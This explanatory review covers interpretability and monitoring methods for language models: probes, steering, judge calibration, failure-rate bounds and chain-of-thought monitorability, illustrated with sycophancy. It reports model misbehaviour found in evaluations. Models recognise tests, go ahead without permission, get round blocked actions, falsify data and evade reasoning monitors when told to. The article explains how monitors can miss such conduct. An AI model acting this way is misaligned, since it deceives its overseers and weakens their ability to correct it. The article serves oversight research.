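# Using observed inputs, outputs and internal signals to guide the training of AI models

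## What can be observed in a language model, and what full interpretability would add

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automatic training procedure rather than by hand. Developers can run the model as often as they like and record everything it computes, but they usually cannot explain why it produced one answer and not another. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to explain this by developing a mechanistic understanding of the model, which is an account of the computation that turns its input into its output.

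Developers train models without a full explanation of how they work, and those who want to correct a model use three kinds of record. Inputs are the texts the model receives: the training data, the user's prompt, and any instructions or documents that accompany the prompt. Outputs are the texts it produces, including any reasoning it writes before its answer. Activations are the numbers it computes in between. Interpretability researchers disagree about how much developers can do with these records without a full explanation, and the disagreement became public at the end of 2025.

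### One prompt and the records it leaves

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users or flatter them to excess. They use the prompt "I believe 18-12 = 5. What do you think 18-12 is?"

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total known as the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update at layer $\ell$ is

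$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers at one position, and attention also reads the positions before it. These lists are activations. Their size is easy to underestimate. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, recorded the residual stream of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per layer. That makes about 43,000 numbers for a single token, and 43 million for a conversation of a thousand tokens.

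After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces written reasoning in the same way, as text that comes before the answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues illustrate the output with the reply "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5." The reply endorses a wrong sum and praises the user for it. The flattery is easy to see in the output, so the example is convenient for asking what the other records add.

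A company that runs its own model can store all of this. A customer who uses the model over the internet normally sees only the prompt and the answer. An outside researcher who has downloaded the weights can record activations but may know little about the training data.

### How post-training shapes the answers

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model is fluent but not yet a useful assistant. Post-training then uses demonstrations, preferences or rewards to shape the model's behaviour.

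Demonstrations are the simplest of these. Developers collect prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token in those answers. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but it is applied to chosen texts.

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with one marked as preferred by a person or by another model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on a fixed set of such pairs. It compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a frozen copy from before training began, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, it computes a margin

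$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

and minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. At the start the two copies are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two answers. Nothing in the formula represents the reason for the preference. If the preferred answers also tend to open with a compliment, training can make compliments likelier too. This is a realistic worry: Aamir and Bin Adil cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues showing that preference models, which score answers in place of human judges, reward sycophantic ones.

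Reinforcement learning dispenses with fixed answers. The model writes its own, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from a preference model or from an automatic test, such as whether a piece of code runs. Either way, training favours whatever raises the score, including habits that nobody intended to reward. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Training then maximises the average of

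$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model costs $2.3\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point and a small one gives the reward more room. DPO derives from this same penalised objective, which is why $\beta$ turns up in both. The penalty is blind to content, though. It charges the same for a tenfold rise in flattery as for a tenfold rise in correct sums.

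### Prediction, control and mechanism

Suppose a developer finds a quantity in the activations that rises when the model flatters. The weakest claim is that this signal predicts the behaviour. A stronger claim is that changing the signal changes the behaviour, and a stronger one still is that the developer understands the mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports.

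To predict praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues subtracted the average activations over examples without praise from the average over examples with it, and used the difference as a direction. Activations further along this direction get a higher praise score. In Qwen3-30B, answers with praise could be distinguished from other answers by layer 8. Their directions reached an AUROC above 0.9, where AUROC is the chance that a random example of the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it (guessing gives 0.5). However, they made the praise examples by adding compliments to the answers, and they read the activations at the end of a sentence, so a high score may partly reflect praise already in the text rather than predict praise to come.

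Aamir and Bin Adil tried to forecast a related behaviour, whether a model would abandon a correct answer after the user objected. They used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A pilot with 52 episodes gave an AUROC of 0.81, but when they tested the direction they had found in the activations on questions not used to build it, the AUROC fell to 0.53, about chance. With 1,536 numbers per episode and so few episodes, some direction will separate almost any labelling of the data. Larger samples did not help. The best cross-validated scores were 0.58 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B, below the threshold of 0.70 set in advance. The same procedure detected whether the prompt contained an objection with an AUROC of 1.000, so the method could detect a signal that was present. Both models are very small, and the result does not contradict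 the one on praise, but it shows how easily a predictive signal can be an artefact.

Showing that a signal controls behaviour requires an intervention, such as steering, which adds a direction to the activations or subtracts it while the model runs: $h' = h + \alpha w$, where $w$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered LLaMA-3.1-8B along the praise direction, the rate of praise changed by an average of 38.75 percentage points across layers, while the most affected other behaviour changed by 7.89. In Qwen3-4B, praise changed by only 3.86 points. The signal therefore influences flattery, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no naturalistic benchmark for praise, and most of the evidence comes from simple, constructed questions.

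A signal that predicts a behaviour accurately may not be a reliable way to control it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, to recognise when Gemma-3-4B was giving up a correct answer under challenge. On the residual stream, the probe was 99.6% accurate. Steering with the same direction sometimes reduced the behaviour, but stronger steering did not consistently reduce it further, and answer quality often suffered. Steering a small set of attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) worked better. In Llama-3.2-3B, it cut the rate at which the model gave up correct answers from 51.7% to 25.0%.

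Being able to steer a model with a signal also doesn't show that the signal means what its label suggests. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a direction meant to suppress sycophancy and found that it captured agreement in general. Under a neutrally worded prompt, steering reduced the model's agreement with correct statements about hard facts by 30%. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated false agreement from genuine agreement, mainly in the middle and later layers, and they point out that a direction built from mixed examples will overlap with every behaviour in the mixture. That would explain why the results differ, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same model.

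To understand the mechanism of sycophancy, researchers would need to know which parts of a prompt trigger it, through which intermediate steps, and under what conditions those steps fail to occur. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show how weaker evidence falls short of this. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but an earlier computation could be driving both the activations and the refusal. If an intervention changes refusal, the researcher may claim that effect for the conditions tested, but may not claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism or expect the effect to hold against new attacks. Researchers have found only fragments of the mechanism for sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues found that the attention heads they identified as influential attend disproportionately to the user's expressions of doubt. *Gotta Catch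 them all* (2026) reports that flattery by the user and group pressure shift different internal directions, so the same sycophantic answer can arise by more than one route, and a developer who blocks one route can't assume the others are blocked.

A fuller account exists for some easier tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built a replacement model, an approximate copy made of 30 million features, units that often track a recognisable concept. Tracing the connections between features suggested that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with "capital" to reach Austin, alongside a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In the original model, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely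 changed the "say a capital" features, and replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the output to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a steering result, because the hypothesis predicted the effect of each change. But they report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture a small fraction of what the model does.

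### The hope for full understanding and the turn away from it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a prominent case for continuing interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wanted a check, like a brain scan for AI, with a high probability of finding problems such as tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its restrictions). He argued that testers find jailbreaks from behaviour alone only by chance, whereas a view of the internals might let developers block them systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model holds. Deception is an even harder problem for behavioural testing, because testers cannot trust a deceptive model's answers. He also listed more ordinary benefits, such as explaining lending decisions where the law requires it.

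Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and said he would bet on a sophisticated, reliable diagnostic within five to ten years. By his own figures, Anthropic was still far from either. It had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

Eight months later, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team would instead pick problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are practical tests on current models that stand in for a goal on future ones. In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, Wiblin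 reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

Much of the reasoning came from the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking activations down into features. The team spent much of 2024 on them, largely improving how faithfully they reconstructed the activations, but found that practical tests were a better guide to the technique's usefulness than reconstruction quality. The team had expected detectors built on these features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the announcement, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good for finding hypotheses nobody had thought of, but do worse than simple probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want. The announcement also lists obstacles to any complete account,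 including persistent approximation errors and networks that compensate when researchers disable a part.

In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this crude method.

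Critics think that the new policy sacrifices understanding for metrics. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes two ways to judge research, by how much it reveals about how a model works and by how much it improves a chosen number, and predicts that the second will replace the first. Research on internals takes extra resources, and if it must still outperform methods that ignore the internals, the surviving projects will be those that did so, regardless of what they explained.

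Google DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding directly. Researchers can hide a goal in a model and see whether colleagues find it, or use a proposed mechanism to make a prediction and then test it. The team grants that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team would keep reverse-engineering as one approach among several and judge it by its results.

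The Sonnet 4.5 case suggests that both sides have a point. A crude method revealed that a test had stopped working, without a theory of the model. The 8% could be the rate at which the model misbehaves when it does not recognise a test, or the subtracted direction could have carried something else that provoked the misbehaviour. The team raises the second possibility but doubts it. Deciding between the two requires understanding the model, and the percentage alone is not enough. Detecting and correcting a known fault therefore looks feasible with the weaker claims, while ruling out a fault that nobody has seen is much closer to what Amodei wanted the brain scan for.

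### The working loop

Amodei compares using interpretability in training to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again. The same cycle works with cruder tools and has five steps: observe, find a cause, choose a change, train and check.

A developer who wants to reduce flattery might begin by sampling answers, scoring them for praise, and watching a praise signal in the activations. The developer then looks for a cause, perhaps a batch of preference pairs that favoured the flattering answer. If the flattery disappears when the developer removes those pairs and retrains, the pairs caused it in the sense that matters for repair, even if the mechanism inside the network is unknown. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a line of research that would start earlier, with signals during training that forecast a behaviour before it is fully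 developed. Proponents of this research object to patching a behaviour in post-training without asking how it arose.

The change could be to drop the pairs, relabel them or alter the reward. For DPO, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) proposes steering the reference model towards the unwanted concept, so that the concept already accounts for part of the preference and the model in training is under less pressure to learn it. Researchers disagree about whether the internal signal should also be used as a training target, because the behaviour can then continue without the detector picking it up. The final check therefore needs a signal that was not used in training, fresh prompts, and tests of neighbouring behaviours, since a model that has stopped flattering its users may also have stopped telling them when they are right.

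## What inputs, outputs and written reasoning can show

To observe a behaviour, a developer first has to turn a complaint such as "the model flatters people" into a rate. The developer chooses a set of prompts, samples and scores the model's answers, and reports the share that show the behaviour. One answer per prompt is not enough to estimate the rate reliably, because software picks each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce flattery on one run and a plain reply on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that this probability is small but above zero for many prompts, including some that the model refuses almost every time.

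The simplest way to score an answer is with a rule, such as a search for a particular word or a test that runs the model's code. Rules are cheap and consistent, but one that detects compliments by searching for "brilliant" would miss most of them. People can recognise compliments in any wording, but human scoring is slow and expensive. Developers therefore do much of the scoring with a judge model, a second language model given written instructions for recognising the behaviour.

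A developer can find out whether training changed a behaviour by running the same prompts and scoring on different checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. OpenAI made this comparison after training its o3 model to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4% across a range of tests, although rare serious failures remained. OpenAI warned that the trained model might have become better at recognising tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

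### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge model reads answers and flags the flattering ones. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the chance that it flags an answer that does flatter, and its specificity $q_0$ is the chance that it passes an answer that does not. If the true share of flattering answers is $\theta$, the share it flags is on average

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this equation for $\theta$, a correction that statisticians have used since 1978:

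$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}.$$

The hats on $\hat q_0$ and $\hat q_1$ mark estimates, which the developer gets from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The paper's running example uses a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. With these values, if the judge flags 42% of answers, the corrected rate of flattery is 20%. If it flags 36% after further training, the corrected rate is 10%, so flattery has halved while the raw rate has fallen by only a seventh.

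The correction adds uncertainty of its own. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(\hat q_0+\hat q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\frac{\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of test answers, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of human-labelled answers without and with the behaviour. Model answers are cheap, so a developer can make the first term as small as desired. The other two shrink only with more human labels. For the judge in the example and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 labels. When the behaviour is rare, $\hat\theta^2$ is close to zero and the term with $q_0$ dominates, so the most useful labels are on answers that turn out to be clean.

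A more basic problem is that false alarms can outnumber real cases when bad answers are rare. If one answer in 10,000 is bad and the judge wrongly flags one clean answer in 1,000, a test of 10,000 answers will produce about ten false alarms for every real case. Someone has to reread the flagged answers to get a meaningful count.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when human annotators also make mistakes, the calibration measures how often the judge agrees with them, which may differ from how often it is right. A developer who knows the annotators' error rates can correct for this too, provided that the judge and the annotators err independently of each other. That is a strong assumption when they are judging flattery or deception, because a well-written answer could fool both.

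The error rates can also differ between two models that a developer wants to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model it released that September, describes a set of coding tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. A judge read the reasoning that Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote on these tasks. Some of Sol's honest attempts looked suspicious to the judge because they included temporary hacks that Sol later removed. Astra tended to describe its cheating in blander terms. Calibrating on one model would have given wrong corrections for the other.

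### How much a clean test rules out

Often a test finds no failures at all. If a model fails at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 10,000 samples contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. A model that failed at that rate would fail 30,000 times over 100 million uses. The true number could be zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses would take 300 million clean samples. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound for $n$ clean samples rises to $3/(0.8n)$, or 0.0375% for 10,000 samples.

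The samples also have to be independent. A developer who draws 100 answers from each of 100 prompts has 10,000 answers but has tried only 100 prompts. If some prompts reliably trigger the failure and others never do, seeing no failures shows only that fewer than about 3% of prompts trigger it.

The $3/n$ rule covers failures that the developer knows to look for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to bound the rate of misbehaviour that nobody at OpenAI had yet described, which is harder. They assumed that their automated audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. With about 700,000 samples, the lowest rate they could rule out was 0.00286%, or roughly $20/n$, which is nearly seven times the $3/n$ bound. They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure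 occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. The chance that it would is a little under 10%.

Jones and colleagues try to learn more from the same number of prompts by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that it produces a given failure. They convert $p$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and keep the ten highest scores. In the extreme tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line and extend it to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of worst-case prompts, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with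 72% for a simpler statistical model. But a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts were sampled, and a factor of ten is a wide margin for a dangerous failure.

A forecast of this kind gives the rate of a failure but no example of it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) is a benchmark for methods that generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can study when it occurs. None of the earlier training methods it compares did better than a simple baseline, which samples until real examples appear and then fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. Collecting those examples is slow when the behaviour is very rare.

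### Why the prompts must match real use

A failure rate is an average over prompts. If $D$ is the mix of prompts and $p(x)$ the elicitation probability of prompt $x$, the rate is

$$\theta_D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[p(x)].$$

A model's rate depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model flatters only users who show it their own poems, and the test contains no poems. The test will find no flattery however many samples the developer draws. The $3/n$ bound will be correct for the test prompts but give no information about users who share their poems. The bound applies to deployment only if the developer draws the test prompts from the mix that the deployed model will receive.

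Developers often choose hard prompts to see how a model behaves under pressure. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. On these prompts, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both had a 0% failure rate for extremist content, but in actual use the rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5 to 2.0 for GPT-5.1. For help with violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on the hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in actual use nearly halved.

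Williams and colleagues therefore replay real conversations. They take de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. A judge scores the replies, and after release the same judge scores real traffic so the researchers can check the forecast. Where the rate of a type of disallowed content had changed by at least half, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

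The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst miss was a 21-fold underestimate, which Williams and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the replay environment and the live product. The forecasts also covered only part of the model's use, because they excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. Old conversations contain no requests for tools that did not yet exist. Coding agents are especially hard to replay, because one task can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and services outside the conversation.

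### What records of real use add

Records of real use contain requests that no tester thought of, and sometimes the consequences of the answer. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had judge models search ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened and then work out whether the assistant had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro, and the assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user reported the lost data in the next message. Newer judge models agreed more closely with human experts' severity ratings. The method can miss harm that leaves the user content, such as flattery.

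OpenAI documented one complete case, from the first complaint to a change in training, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins in the model's metaphors asked colleagues to include the word when they looked into the complaints. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. Goblins became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and usage records now linked them to the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style setting that accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per response, it mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

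OpenAI then compared training answers that contained the creature words with answers that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. Over the course of training, the words had also become more common in answers produced without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in answers produced with it. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it overused the words too, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress them. The account gives no figure for a model trained entirely after the change, which would be the best test of whether the fix worked.

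A word count was enough to measure this behaviour, and no test designed in advance would have included goblins. The same records can also reveal more serious faults. GPT-5.1 developed a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues later found that auditing replayed conversations would have exposed this before release. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents, turned the failures into new tests, and adjusted the model's training. Better scores on those tests coincided with safer behaviour in use. However, developers can learn from use only after somebody has encountered the failure, which is acceptable for minor faults like the goblins but not for faults that cause irreversible harm.

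### Reading the written reasoning

Developers can treat a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, as another output and check it with a monitor. A monitor is any system that reads a model's text or activations and scores them for a property such as deception. The reasoning is most useful when the same action could be innocent or not. For example, if a model does badly on a test, its answers don't show whether it was unable to do better or chose not to.

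In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra often asked the user for permission before doing something questionable, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, Astra's reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated, whereas its actions alone could have been explained by a misunderstanding. Reasoning can also reveal an inclination that the model has not acted on. On one set of difficult hacking tasks, 43% of a sample of Sol's reasoning records included speculation about other agents that it might contact, compared with under 4% for Astra.

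Written reasoning can be incomplete, because a model can do part of the work in its activations without writing it down. It can also be unfaithful, giving reasons other than the ones that determined the answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score written reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). The leading models they tested in 2025 did well on both. They recommend using the scores to track ordinary changes in training, and say that a model trying to mislead its readers requires separate tests.

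Faithfulness and usefulness to a monitor do not always occur together. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave three openly available models factual questions with a hint from an authority. A monitor could tell which answers the hint had changed, although seven different analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. By contrast, on questions about security flaws in code, probes and interventions on the activations found signals that influenced the answer, but a monitor reading the text did no better than always guessing the more common outcome, even when given the reference answer.

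How well a monitor can judge a model from its written reasoning depends heavily on where the decisive information enters. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which monitors did worse when a planted clue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the intermediate steps. A clue that gives away the answer leaves the model little to work out in writing. Performance also depends on how capable the monitor is and whether it can see the original prompt. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. The first is that the model writes down its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.

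### The decline reported for GPT-6 Astra

That condition has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI measured monitorability with a score that *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that flags a random half of cases scores 0.25, and one that is right on 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative cases scores 0.81.

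When the monitor saw only the reasoning, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed at greater lengths but did not close everywhere. On health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion, Astra's answers shifted with the opinion, while its reasoning gave what looked like an ordinary, independent medical argument. Astra's final answers to these questions still acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol overall, though OpenAI attributes part of that gain to the monitor's errors on Sol. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

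OpenAI also tested Astra under instructions to avoid detection. Astra sometimes succeeded, and it controlled what it wrote in its reasoning better than Sol did. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion is mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. The risk may soon extend to more tasks, because Astra can already do far more than earlier models without written reasoning.

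The cause is still unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, which could have taught the model to conceal things. It is also fairly confident that a change of architecture did not cause the model's greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Several outside safety researchers still feared that other companies would take the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called this kind of oversight valuable but "fragile".

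Astra's less readable reasoning makes it harder to judge whether it behaves better than Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. The monitor relied on the models' reasoning, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less. That would explain the whole difference only if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol. Tests that score actions suggest that much of the improvement is real. In simulated office work, Astra tried to get round warnings or blocked actions in 19% of the runs where it met them, compared with 64% for Sol.

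Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether Astra would falsify data in a simulated research task. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 further runs with a prompt explaining the harm false data would cause. By the $3/n$ rule, the second result puts the failure rate below 0.015% for that prompt in that simulation. But Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI has responded by looking for alternatives to written reasoning, including monitors that read the activations.

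## Reading activations with probes and other detectors

A model computes activations for every answer it gives, so a developer who runs the model can read them with little extra computation. It is harder to turn thousands of numbers per token into something useful. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, which reduces the activations to one score for one property, such as flattery.

### Building a linear probe

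A developer who wants a probe for flattery first collects answers and has people or a judge model label each one as flattering or not. The language model then processes every labelled answer again, while software saves the activations $h$ at a chosen layer. The probe computes

$$s = w\cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. For a model with 1,536 numbers per layer, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, the whole probe has 1,537 adjustable numbers.

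Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model itself unchanged. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for falsehoods and sabotage, uses the standard logistic loss,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right),$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ if answer $i$ is a falsehood and $-1$ if it isn't. A score of 3 costs 0.05 on a falsehood and 3.05 on a true answer, so confident mistakes are expensive. Developers often pass the score through $\sigma$, the same function as in the DPO loss, and read the result as a probability.

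The developer also has to choose which layer to probe. *Telling FIBS* fits separate probes at six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the earliest layer at which a probe does best on validation data, usually a middle layer.

Every token in an answer has its own activations, so the developer needs a rule for reducing many scores to one. The developer can read a single position. Von Klinski and colleagues use the marker that ends the answer, because it is identical in every transcript. The developer can also average the scores over all tokens or take the highest. Averaging suits a property that runs through the whole text, while a single compliment in a long answer is easier to find with the maximum.

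Finally, the developer sets a threshold $\tau$ and flags any answer that scores above it. The developer should choose the threshold using answers that were not used to fit the probe, and measure the final error rates on a third set. The choice depends on how bad the developer considers each kind of error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers gave a missed attack a weight of 5, a false alarm on a harmless security question 2, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic 50, then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data.

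### Errors when the behaviour is rare

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad answers that a probe flags, the same as a judge model's sensitivity. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean answers it flags, or one minus the specificity. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarises the probe's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random bad answer scores above a random clean one, so it is 1 if every bad answer scores above every clean one and 0 if the order is reversed.

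As with judge models, false alarms can outnumber real cases when the behaviour is rare. Take a probe that catches 95% of bad answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones, and suppose that one answer in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are bad, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean answers. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 8.7%, are real. In general, if $\rho$ is the share of answers that are bad,

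$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\rho}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\rho+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\rho)}.$$

The false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%, with no loss of true positives, for half of the alarms to be real. AUROC can be close to 1 even when most alarms are false. The probe in this example would have an AUROC of 0.9975 if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width.

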